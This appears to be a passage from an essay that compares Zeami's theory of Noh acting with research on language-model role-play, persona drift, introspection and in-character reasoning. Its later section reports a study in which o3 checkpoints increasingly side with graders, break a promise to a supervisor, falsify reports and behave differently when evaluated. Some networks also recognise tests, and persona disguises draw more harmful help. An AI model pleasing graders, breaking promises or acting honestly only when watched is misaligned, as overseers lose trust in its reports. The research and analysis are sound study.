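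The economist from Alibaba is playing a role and keeping its default identity at once, but badly, like an actor playing Hamlet who gives his own address when asked where he lives. Lu and colleagues chose fifty such roles, all close to the Assistant, because networks usually took them on without giving up their identity as an AI. As they moved a network away from the Assistant, a character with a human name or a made-up machine's name replaced this mixture. So it seems that a network can be either immersed in a role or distant from it, but not fully both.

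But the way they built the axis would produce a choice of this kind whether or not anything of the Assistant remained in the roles. Subtracting one average from another removes whatever the two have in common. The pattern for validating the user's emotions was nearly as active in Poppy as in the Assistant, and a pattern equally active in both would contribute almost nothing to the difference. The axis therefore measures what changes when a network takes on a role and can't show what stays, so it doesn't contradict Danilov and colleagues.

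It does show that networks easily leave their default persona. They stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when the conversation was about code or editing, but drifted away, without being asked to play anyone, when users disclosed distress or pressed them to describe their inner lives. A network's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. The drift matters because networks far from the Assistant were more likely to help with harmful requests, though a network playing an angel was about as far away as one playing a demon and behaved much better. Lu and colleagues kept the networks' internal numbers from falling below a typical value on the axis. This cut harmful replies to prompts that use a persona as a disguise by nearly 60 percent, without making the networks worse at other tasks.

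The default also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B and compared each with the English one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. Spanish was closest to English at 0.911, and Swahili was furthest away at 0.378. Two separate estimates of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so chance accounts for little of the gap. Languages with fewer web pages generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621, although it is well represented online and a Chinese company built the model.

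Translation may have contributed to these differences, since another network translated all the prompts and no person checked the translations. But the differences have some effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues found that steering away from the Assistant produced slightly more harmful help when they used a language's own axis than when they used the English one. A network that keeps something of its default self when it plays a janitor in English may keep less of it, or something different, when it plays him in Swahili. An actor who performs in two languages may also feel like a slightly different person in each, but he has the same body in both.

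### Keeping a default without watching it

An actor from Glasgow may keep his accent in every part he plays. Something of his usual self remains active and affects how he sounds, but he may not be listening to himself or even notice the accent. The experiments on role-playing networks have mostly found traits that persist in this way. The Assistant stays reassuring when it plays a dog and cautious when it plays Isolde Varne, but a trait can persist without carrying any information about the performance.

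The feature for validating the user's emotions comes closest to an awareness of the audience, because it concerns the user. But Danilov and colleagues looked for features mainly between the user's message and the reply, before Poppy had said anything. There, the feature seems to respond to how the user already feels. Zeami's actor needs to know how his own figure appears to the audience. For Poppy, that would mean information about whether her barking cheers the user up or annoys them.

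The Assistant's commentary is more directly about the performance, since it concerns how to play the part. But a network can explain at length how an elf should talk without detecting that its own elf sounds stiff and formal. To find detached seeing in a network, researchers would have to identify a pattern that tracks the impression its lines are making while the network stays in character, then alter that pattern and see whether the next line changes.

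## Does a network play better when it also watches itself playing?

Networks that write reasoning before each line can play a character slightly better, provided the reasoning stays close to the character. This is at most a limited form of self-observation, because the reasoning comes before the line exists. Zeami's actor corrects himself while he is dancing, and a network that did the same would have to track how its lines seemed to an audience as it wrote them. Such tracking would be easiest to find in written reasoning, because people can read it.

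### Losing the part while thinking about it

Developers train networks to reason in writing mostly on mathematics and code, where this helps a great deal, but such reasoning can spoil a performance. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) proposes that a network should reason from inside its role, so that one playing a historical figure would share the knowledge and biases of that figure's time.

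*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways ordinary reasoning goes wrong when a network plays a role. In attention diversion, the network reasons about the problem and stops taking the role into account. For example, if a user asks a network playing a ship's captain how to shorten sail in a gale, it works out the correct steps and then recites them like a manual. In style drift, the network still takes the captain into account but reasons about him in formal, orderly prose, and his reply comes out stiff.

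Their remedy was to train a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, in two stages. First, they had a strong reasoning network write thoughts and replies for many characters, with instructions to base them on each character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motives, and trained the smaller model to imitate the results. Then they collected scenes that call for analysis and scenes that call for vivid interaction, and had the strong network reason about each scene in both a factual style and the character's style. They trained the smaller model to prefer the factual style for analysis and the character's style for vivid scenes.

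On CharacterBench, which rates qualities such as memory, consistent behavior and human-likeness, a version trained on dialogue without reasoning averaged 3.19. Ordinary reasoning raised the average to 3.57, and reasoning in character raised it to 3.69. When Tang and colleagues made the model with ordinary reasoning reason for longer, by replacing its stop signal with words such as "wait", its average fell to 3.05, below that of the version trained without reasoning. Longer reasoning did no harm on SocialBench, which mostly asks multiple-choice questions about social situations. Longer reasoning therefore seems to hurt acting more than it hurts answering questions about people.

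They also stopped the ordinary reasoner from writing any thoughts before it replied, and it still scored 3.49. Most of its advantage over the version without reasoning therefore came from what it had learned in training.

One of their characters is an arrogant, profit-driven owner of a bun shop. After the full training, the network has him tell an employee, "You think I'm wrong? You're just a lowly employee." The thoughts behind such a reply are meant to be the owner's own, and the method includes no step for considering how he comes across. The method makes the network more immersed in the character, so its success isn't evidence that self-observation helps.

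### Elizabeth Bennet in two voices

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the character's thoughts from the performer's. Before each reply, the network writes a third-person plan for playing the role, which users don't see. The reply then mixes the character's first-person thoughts with actions and speech. If S is the setting and x the conversation so far, the network draws a plan s from p(s | S, x) and then a reply y, which depends on that plan, from p(y | S, x, s). The plan cannot depend on the reply, because the network writes the plan first.

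In one of their examples, the network plays Elizabeth Bennet from *Pride and Prejudice*. Lady Catherine has just tried to make her promise not to marry Mr Darcy. Elizabeth's father has called her to his study, where he taps a letter on his desk and says he trusts she is not too troubled by recent events.

In the planning voice, the network writes that Mr Bennet's tone is sardonic and that he wants to see how Elizabeth reacts. The plan is for her to hide her worry behind composure. The network drafts "I am fine, Father", which it labels too dismissive, and "I am worried, sir", which it labels too vulnerable, then settles on something in between. In Elizabeth's voice, it begins with her thought, "His tone is light, but the air feels heavy." She smooths her dress to hide a tremor and says, "I believe I can manage, Father," adding that she is curious about the letter.

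The rejected drafts come closer to detached seeing than anything else in these studies of written reasoning. The network writes a line, comments on how it would come across, and then writes a different one, so it at least appears to use that judgment to choose its words. To test whether the comments affected the choice, a researcher would have to change "too dismissive" to "right balance" and see whether Elizabeth then said she was fine.

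The two voices are also less separate than the design requires. Du and colleagues count it as an error if the planner writes as the character, for instance "I feel so scared right now" instead of a plan to portray Elizabeth as scared. But in their own example, the planner describes Lady Catherine's visit as the occasion "where I refused to promise not to marry Darcy". The planner seems to have slipped into the role, much as Paul Mounet's inner watcher sometimes got carried away by the performance.

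The network learned to plan partly from examples revised in hindsight. Novels give a character's words but no performer's plan for them, so Du and colleagues had another network draft plans for dialogue from 760 books, then rewrite each draft to fit what the character said next. Actors who explain a performance afterwards may also revise their account of what they planned to fit what they did.

### What the plan adds

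Du and colleagues started from the model Qwen3-32B. Its score rose by 30.26 points out of 100 on CoSER, a benchmark in which networks act out scenes from novels and a judge network deducts points for flaws. On the Minimax Role-Play Bench, which uses 100-turn conversations, its score rose from 50.76 to 65.73.

These gains are the combined effect of the plan, a large set of new training dialogues, and reinforcement learning, in which a second network rewarded the better replies. Du and colleagues separated their effects on CoSER.

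| Version | CoSER score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.86 | |
| Trained on the new dialogues, without the third-person plan | 48.64 | 25.78 |
| Trained on them with the plan | 50.92 | 2.28 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 53.12 | 2.20 |

The plan accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement. It helped most with fidelity to the character, which rose by 3.21 points. The version without the plan could still write the character's first-person thoughts, so the comparison separates the effect of the planning voice from that of the new data and the reinforcement learning.

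The plans average 580 tokens, so the network that writes them also does much more computation before it speaks. The result therefore doesn't show that the third person matters. A fairer comparison would have the network write 580 tokens of Elizabeth's own thoughts instead of a plan.

In *CogDual* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the network reasons only from the character's point of view. It first describes the surroundings and what the other characters are doing, feeling and intending, then the character's own memories, emotions, intentions and strategy. *CogDual* calls this second step self-awareness, but the self is the character. An actor who followed the method would know that the woman in *Izutsu* misses her husband, but not how he himself looks from behind.

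Their best version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.97 on CoSER, compared with 43.85 for the untrained model. Before reinforcement learning it scored 55.44, while a version trained on the same amount of ordinary long reasoning scored 52.20. What the network reasons about therefore seems to matter, as Tang and colleagues also found. (These scores aren't comparable with those for HER, because the two groups used different judges. GPT-4o scored 54.76 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 27.69 in Du and colleagues'.)

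One of the rewards that Liu and colleagues used bears on whether reasoning guides the output. They took a line from the novel and compared how probable it was with the network's reasoning and without it:

R = [p(line | context, reasoning) / p(line | context)]^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the line, so R is an average ratio per token. If R is above 1, the reasoning has made the author's line more likely. Rewarding a high R trains the network to write reasoning that affects its next line. But the reasoning could produce a high R by correctly describing the letter on the desk, without mentioning how Elizabeth's answer sounds.

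*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simpler step. Before replying, the network must identify which of ten elements of the character, such as worldview, emotion or style, matters at that moment, and describe it. It earns one reward for agreeing with a reference answer and another for a reply that resembles a reference reply. With 650 training examples, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.726 to 3.832 on CharacterBench, slightly above the 3.737 it reached with the earlier method from *Thinking in Character*. Its memory score improved most, while its human-likeness score fell a little. The training examples came from CharacterBench itself, which may have helped raise the scores. A network that names "style" has attended to how the character should sound, which is different from detecting how its own reply sounds.

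### Clairon between the lines

HER is the only one of these methods that deliberately includes a voice outside the role, and it resembles Diderot's account of acting more than Zeami's. Before every line, HER's network judges the effect from outside the role and decides how Elizabeth should sound, then speaks as her. Diderot's Mlle Clairon also judged her effects in advance, on her sofa.

The plan would also break Zeami's rule of no-mind, which excludes deliberate thought, because choosing between three drafts of a sentence is deliberate if anything a network does can be. In HER's favor, the plan is hidden from the audience, like the strings in Zeami's comparison of an actor to a puppet, and a Noh pupil also has to think about his posture.

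But even the pupil notices his shoulders while he is dancing, whereas HER's planner works on a line before the network delivers it. If the line turns stiff halfway through, the format has no place for noticing this until the next turn. The network could then look back at its earlier replies, but its earlier plans are no longer in the conversation, so it couldn't check whether Elizabeth had come across as intended. In the published example, the plan is about Mr Bennet's last remark and Elizabeth's next one.

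However, a network does more than its written reasoning shows. It makes a large calculation for every token, including each word Elizabeth speaks, and writes down only the token. If a network observes itself while performing, it probably does so in these calculations. Researchers have begun to test whether networks can detect anything about their own calculations.

### An injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by injecting patterns into the internal numbers of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed. To make a pattern for shouting, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal numbers as it read text in capital letters and subtracted those recorded for a control text. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a pattern might be injected, injected it, and asked whether the model detected an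 injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, at the best layer and strength. In the capitals example, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written any text that could have revealed the injection, so the detection must have happened internally. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they often added details about the experience that nobody could check.

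Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes and doesn't come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. Lindsey's evidence that models meet this last requirement is indirect. When a researcher stimulates the concept "love", a model may say the word without representing that the thought is there. But it seems to need that further representation to answer "yes" when asked about unexpected thoughts.

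Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to acting because it concerns a model's own words. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's calculations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently consulted its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant what it said. An actor does something similar when he tells a slip from a deliberate pause, although the model did so only afterwards, when asked.

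Lindsey also had models copy out a sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums was present in some layers as they wrote, and every model tested could do this to some degree. So a network can write one thing while representing another. But aquariums have nothing to do with how the sentence reads, so this is closer to Dion Boucicault's wandering mind than to detached seeing.

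Even perfect introspection would not amount to detached seeing. A model that detects an injected thought is like an actor who feels a nudge on his shoulder but still has to know how the shoulder looks to the audience. Introspection still matters, because without some access to its own states a network could observe itself only through its finished words.

### False alarms

Two studies from 2026 repeated Lindsey's test on models whose internal numbers anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* focuses on Google's Gemma3-27B and measures how often the model reports an injected thought when none was injected. The table compares the model before chatbot training, the finished chatbot, and a version from which the researchers removed the internal pattern that produces refusals.

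| Gemma3-27B | Noticed an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatbot training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Chatbot | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chatbot without refusals | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The untrained version says yes to more injections than the chatbot does, but the last column shows that it says yes about as often without an injection, so its answers carry no information. The chatbot misses most injections, but when it reports one, it is right. Removing refusals raised its detection rate nearly sixfold. Apparently the training that teaches chatbots to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports. The chatbot named the right concept less often than it noticed an injection, in 4.6 percent of trials before refusals were removed and 24.1 percent after.

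The researchers traced part of the mechanism. Some features in Gemma favor the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to unusual disturbances and turn the "no" features down. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability from training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not from training on good replies alone. The subject of the pairs made little difference. A Noh teacher who says "that is wrong" gives the student a similar contrast, although the resemblance may be superficial.

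In the other study, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and a Llama model gave none in 50. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples. In the middle layers, an injection often made the odds of "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times higher than in the controls, but later layers suppressed much of this increase before the models answered. Detecting that something is wrong wouldn't be enough for Zeami's actor, who has to know that his shoulders are raised before he can lower them.

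*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma detected injected thoughts best as the Assistant. When the researchers swapped or removed the speakers' roles, it detected them less often but raised no false alarms. But it began to report thoughts that nobody had injected when the researchers presented the test as a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

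A playwright writing Bob would also invent whatever made a good scene. This may mean only that a character's claims about itself are part of the fiction, while the network still registers its own states. Either way, researchers would have to look inside the network to learn whether it is observing its performance as Poppy the dog, because asking Poppy how the performance is going won't reveal that.

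### Catching it during the line

A network that observes itself while performing should be able to respond to things it could not have planned for. Suppose a network is playing Poppy without writing any plan, and halfway through her reply a researcher replaces a few of her words with a polite sentence in the Assistant's manner. If the network is observing its own performance, some internal pattern should register that Poppy sounds wrong, and the rest of the reply should return to her voice without commenting on the change.

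Poppy's recovery alone wouldn't show that the network had detected the slip, because the conversation up to that point is full of barking and a network that simply continued it would bark again. The researcher would have to suppress the pattern and see whether Poppy then stayed polite. It would also help to give the polite sentence to another character in the scene. If the pattern responded the same way, the network would be detecting any change of style, not specifically a fault in its own part.

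Høffding's interviews with the string quartet left open whether immersion and observation happen at once or alternate quickly. A researcher could use the same recordings to answer that question for a network, because a network's internal numbers can be read at every token. If the patterns for Poppy and for how she is coming across were both active on the same words, and each affected what came next, the network would be doing both at once, whereas if the patterns alternated, it would be switching between the two.

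"At once" still needs qualifying, because a network computes each token layer by layer, and the observing might happen a few layers after the acting. The comparison with Zeami would still hold, because his actor also has to feel his shoulders rise before he can lower them, and he does both without interrupting the dance.

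## Whose eyes does the performer borrow, and does that become mere pleasing?

A performer who knows how he looks to the audience can use that knowledge to flatter them. Suppose the actor in *Izutsu* rushes at the well, as one did in 1954 to a critic's annoyance, and the audience gasps. If he is of one mind with them, he knows how exciting he looked, and tomorrow he may rush harder. Self-centred seeing at least gives an actor a view of his own. If he replaces it with the audience's view, he may have no grounds for disagreeing with them, and may come to judge every performance by whether people liked it.

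### "What is useful is good"

Zeami's own writings strongly support this objection. In the last part of *Fūshikaden*, which Gerould reprints, he writes that good and bad are not fixed: "what is useful is good, and what is not useful is bad", and what is useful changes from one performance to the next. Different audiences welcome different kinds of acting, and when he asks which of these flowers is the true one, he answers that it depends on the occasion.

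Zeami therefore advises actors to build a repertoire wide enough to suit any taste, because someone who can offer only spring flowers will lose his audience in summer. In a contest lasting several days, an actor should save his best play for the most important day and hold back on the others, even if the audience gets bored and thinks he has nothing more to offer.

Some spectators also count for more than others because of their rank. In Hosei University's text of *Kakyō*, Zeami considers what to do if a nobleman arrives when the day's programme has reached its fast finale. The nobleman's mind is still at the introduction. Everyone else falls quiet because of him, and the mood of the whole place slips back. Zeami advises the actor to choose a good play from the middle of the programme, perform it with some of the gravity of an opening, win him over, and then lead everyone back to the faster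 pace. He admits that even this won't work completely.

Zeami's actor aims to delight his audience, which helps explain why *The Words of Zeami* can offer his advice to business people as strategies for surviving fierce competition. But the actor doesn't simply give people what they ask for. Zeami thought that an actor who plays nothing but demons will never interest anyone in them, whereas a graceful actor succeeds as a demon because nobody expected it of him. In *Shūgyokutokka*, also in Hosei University's edition, Zeami asks why the same master succeeds one day and fails the next. He suggests that the performance may not have suited the season, the hour, the size of the place or the crowd. He advises the actor to balance the mood, with a brighter voice on a gloomy day and a more restrained one when everyone is lively. Such an actor pays close attention to his audience and gives them something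 they lack. He still does it to delight them, though, so these examples show only that Zeami had an intelligent idea of pleasing.

### Village and capital

Yusa reports that the scholar Nishio Minoru, drawing mainly on *Kakyō* and *Shikadō*, interpreted *riken no ken* as the principle of "caring for the common folk". The opposite reading is that Zeami wanted his actors to see themselves through the eyes of a cultivated few.

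Nishio can point to a remark from 1423, translated by Yusa, that the fame of Noh depends on the audience's appraisal "both in the city and in the village". In *Fūshikaden*, Zeami goes further and argues that a troupe prospers by the affection of the many, so an actor should adapt to the time and place until even undiscerning eyes are convinced. The record of his talks after the age of sixty, in Hosei University's text, quotes this passage again, so he evidently still held the idea as he grew older and more interested in connoisseurs. The policy also seems to have worked, since Sakai writes in the introduction to the Spanish *Kakyō* that Zeami's company became extremely popular with ordinary people while the shogun Yoshimochi was hostile to it.

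The elitist reading has good evidence too, most of it from *Kakyō*. Zeami says that nobody makes a name without winning praise in the capital. An actor who works there lives among connoisseurs. If he starts to go stale, he can tell from their faces and criticism, and his faults gradually disappear. Zeami quotes a saying that mugwort growing among hemp grows straight without anyone correcting it. An actor who goes home to the provinces tries hard not to forget the capital's style, and clings to his good points until they become mannerisms. The same thing happens to an old actor who keeps repeating whatever made him famous and doesn't notice that people have come to dislike it.

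Later in the treatise, Zeami describes three ways for a performance to succeed. A performance that succeeds by sight pleases everybody, including people who know little about Noh. One that succeeds by hearing draws people in quietly with its music, and provincial connoisseurs don't think much of it. In one that succeeds by the mind, a supreme master performs a play with little to offer in song, dance, role-playing or plot, yet something in its bareness is moving. Zeami calls this a chilled performance. He says that even fairly good connoisseurs fail to recognize it, and that those in the provinces would never suspect that it existed.

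These passages fit together if Zeami wanted different things from different spectators. The country audience has to enjoy itself because the troupe depends on it for a living, and the connoisseurs tell the actor what is wrong with his performance. Nishio's phrase describes the aim of pleasing the country audience well, but it is a doubtful definition of *riken no ken*, because the passage on dancing mentions only the audience, without separating common people from connoisseurs. Whose eyes the actor borrows matters for qualities that some spectators can't see, but it hardly matters for the fault Zeami discusses in that passage, since a farmer can see a hunched back as well as a courtier can.

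Yusa also mentions connoisseurs whose tastes are broader than other people's. In *Shūgyokutokka*, the superior spectators have "expansive vision" and can enjoy many kinds of flower, not merely cherry blossom.

### Forgetting the applause

Zeami also advised spectators on how to judge. He writes in *Kakyō* that some have a good eye but don't understand Noh, others understand it but lack the eye, and a good spectator has both. He warns against drawing conclusions from a master's bad day or a poor actor's good one, and then quotes a maxim: forget how well the performance is going and look at the Noh; forget the Noh and look at the actor; forget the actor and look at the mind; forget the mind and know the Noh.

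A spectator at *Izutsu* might first ignore the gasps at the well, and the fame of the actor who caused them, to attend to the dancing and singing. Next she stops judging the dancing as technique and considers the actor. Zeami says that some actors with fine voices and accomplished dancing never become masters, while others with poor voices are famous throughout the country, so she can't judge how good he is by technique alone. She then looks past him to the mind that directs the performance, which may be most apparent when he is doing nothing.

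The last step is harder to explain. The verb changes from "look" to "know", and Yusa adds in brackets that the spectator forgets her own mind as well as the actor's, which fits Yusa's theory of no-mind. A plainer explanation is that a spectator who keeps searching for the actor's mind is looking for the puppet's strings, which Zeami wanted hidden. Once she knows how to find the actor's mind, she can stop searching and take in the whole performance again, understanding it better than she did at the start.

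Zeami first tells the spectator to disregard success, including the applause of everyone around her. An actor who shared her view would have no reason to rush at the well merely because people gasped.

### Standards and approval

The two philosophers who explain detached seeing as perception could answer similarly, since their actor shares learned standards with experienced spectators. He corrects himself by those standards, whatever the people in front of him think, so he can disappoint an audience and still be right. Otherwise Zeami's chilled performance would make no sense, because almost nobody present can tell how good it is.

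But audiences helped set those standards. Because tastes differ so much, *Kakyō* advises taking as the model a master whom the whole country acclaims. The standard is then a performer instead of an audience, but the capital's praise made him famous. Patrons may have influenced even the highest category. In a note, Yusa cites the editor Konishi's observation that Zōami, the rival whom Yoshimochi preferred to Zeami, valued this chilled quality. An actor who had absorbed such a standard could sincerely believe he was serving his art while serving a ruler's taste.

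So shared standards protect an actor from one evening's audience better than they protect him from the taste of his time. They are still worth having, because a standard that many actors and critics have argued about changes less easily than a crowd's mood. The actor can use it to resist the crowd's judgment, or to correct himself when he is popular but getting worse. Zeami's career suggests that he didn't simply follow approval. Gerould attributes his fall from favour partly to the new shogun's preference for lively, colourful Noh with more imitation. Zeami had written that an actor should adapt to the taste of the moment, yet he did not win this patron back. He may have refused to change or been unable to, and court politics may have left him no chance.

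### What the grader wants

The same worry applies to networks, because developers train them partly on the judgements of people and of automatic graders, such as programs that test code. A trained network may do what its developers intended, or it may do whatever it has learned that the graders reward. As long as the graders reward what the developers intended, nobody can tell which it is doing by watching the network.

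Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what networks had learned about their graders. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as company memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a network on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary coding tasks. If G is the grader, D the opposing party and f one of the two styles, the measure is

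gap = R(G wants f, D wants the other) − R(G wants the other, D wants f)

where R is how often the copy used f. A positive gap means that the network sided with the grader. (For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that a style the network almost always used could still show a change.)

In early trials with only one party, a network trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would approve of the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They also avoided simply stating the preferences in the prompt, because networks sometimes recognized this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

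The study mainly tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. This increase was clear on short Python problems and uneven on some other tasks. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

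Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the experiment was repeated with honesty. A network had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader wants the task finished and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
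| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though the same documents described the leadership as caring more about finishing. In a second test, which gave the network an incentive to falsify a report, the late version's behavior again depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

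Anyone who saw only the 9 percent would think the network was fairly honest. It resembles an actor who dances with restraint while connoisseurs are watching and wildly after they leave. Højmark and colleagues worry about this because a network that follows its grader has nothing to keep it to its developers' intentions when no grader is present.

Most of these were coding tasks, and the experiment measured the effect of what a network had learned about its grader's preferences, which is different from tracking the impression a particular line makes. But the result suggests a problem with applying the tests derived from *Kakyō* to networks. A network could pass them by representing how its output appears to others and using this to guide the output, even if it did so only to flatter them.

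### Learning to flatter

Sycophancy in a chatbot usually means telling users what they want to hear. To check that their method worked, Højmark and colleagues deliberately produced a broader kind in the open model gpt-oss-120b through role-play. They told the model to act on behalf of one party, gave it tasks in which the parties disagreed, and kept the responses in which it did what that party wanted. Then they removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing this party were its own goal, and trained it on the results, which turned the role into a disposition. They made three such models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

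On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which audience each model had been trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training moved it towards users, but not far enough. Evidently, a network trained to please one audience can still be influenced by an earlier tendency to please another.

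Training a network to cheat on coding tests had a larger effect, though its size varied greatly between models. In gpt-oss-120b, the training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on one feature of style from 33 points to 86. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

### The girl, the grader and the good reader

When a network plays the ship's captain for a ten-year-old girl, it has at least three possible audiences. The first is the girl, who is present like a theatre audience. The second is the grader, who resembles the judge of a contest and whose verdict has shaped the network even though he isn't in the room. The third is someone who knows both sea stories and children, and who has both the eye and the knowledge that Zeami asked of a good spectator.

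Zeami's division of labour suggests that the network should notice the girl's reactions but judge the story by the good reader's standards. The girl is the best authority on whether the drowning sailors frighten her. But she may beg for a bloodier storm at bedtime, or praise a dull story because the captain keeps telling her how clever she is. The good reader would notice her fear and pleasure and still think the flattery had spoiled the story. A network that judged its own performance as this reader would might sometimes have to disappoint the girl a little.

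This creates a problem that Zeami didn't have to consider. He could let people in the capital decide who counted as a connoisseur, whereas a developer who chooses the good reader is choosing for families with very different ideas of a bedtime story. Zeami also wanted to convince undiscerning spectators, and that aim is a useful check here, because a standard that bored or upset most children would be a poor one for bedtime stories, however refined its defenders were.

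Choosing a better audience would not show that the network had adopted that audience's standards either. The developer would have to turn the good reader's judgement into a score to train the network, and the network might learn to pursue the score instead. Højmark and colleagues' method could help show which it had learned. Researchers could teach one copy of the network that its grader rewards flattering the child and that good readers dislike it, teach another copy the reverse, and ask both for the story of the storm. If only the first copy's captain kept telling the girl how clever she was, the network would be following the grader's preferences rather than the good reader's.
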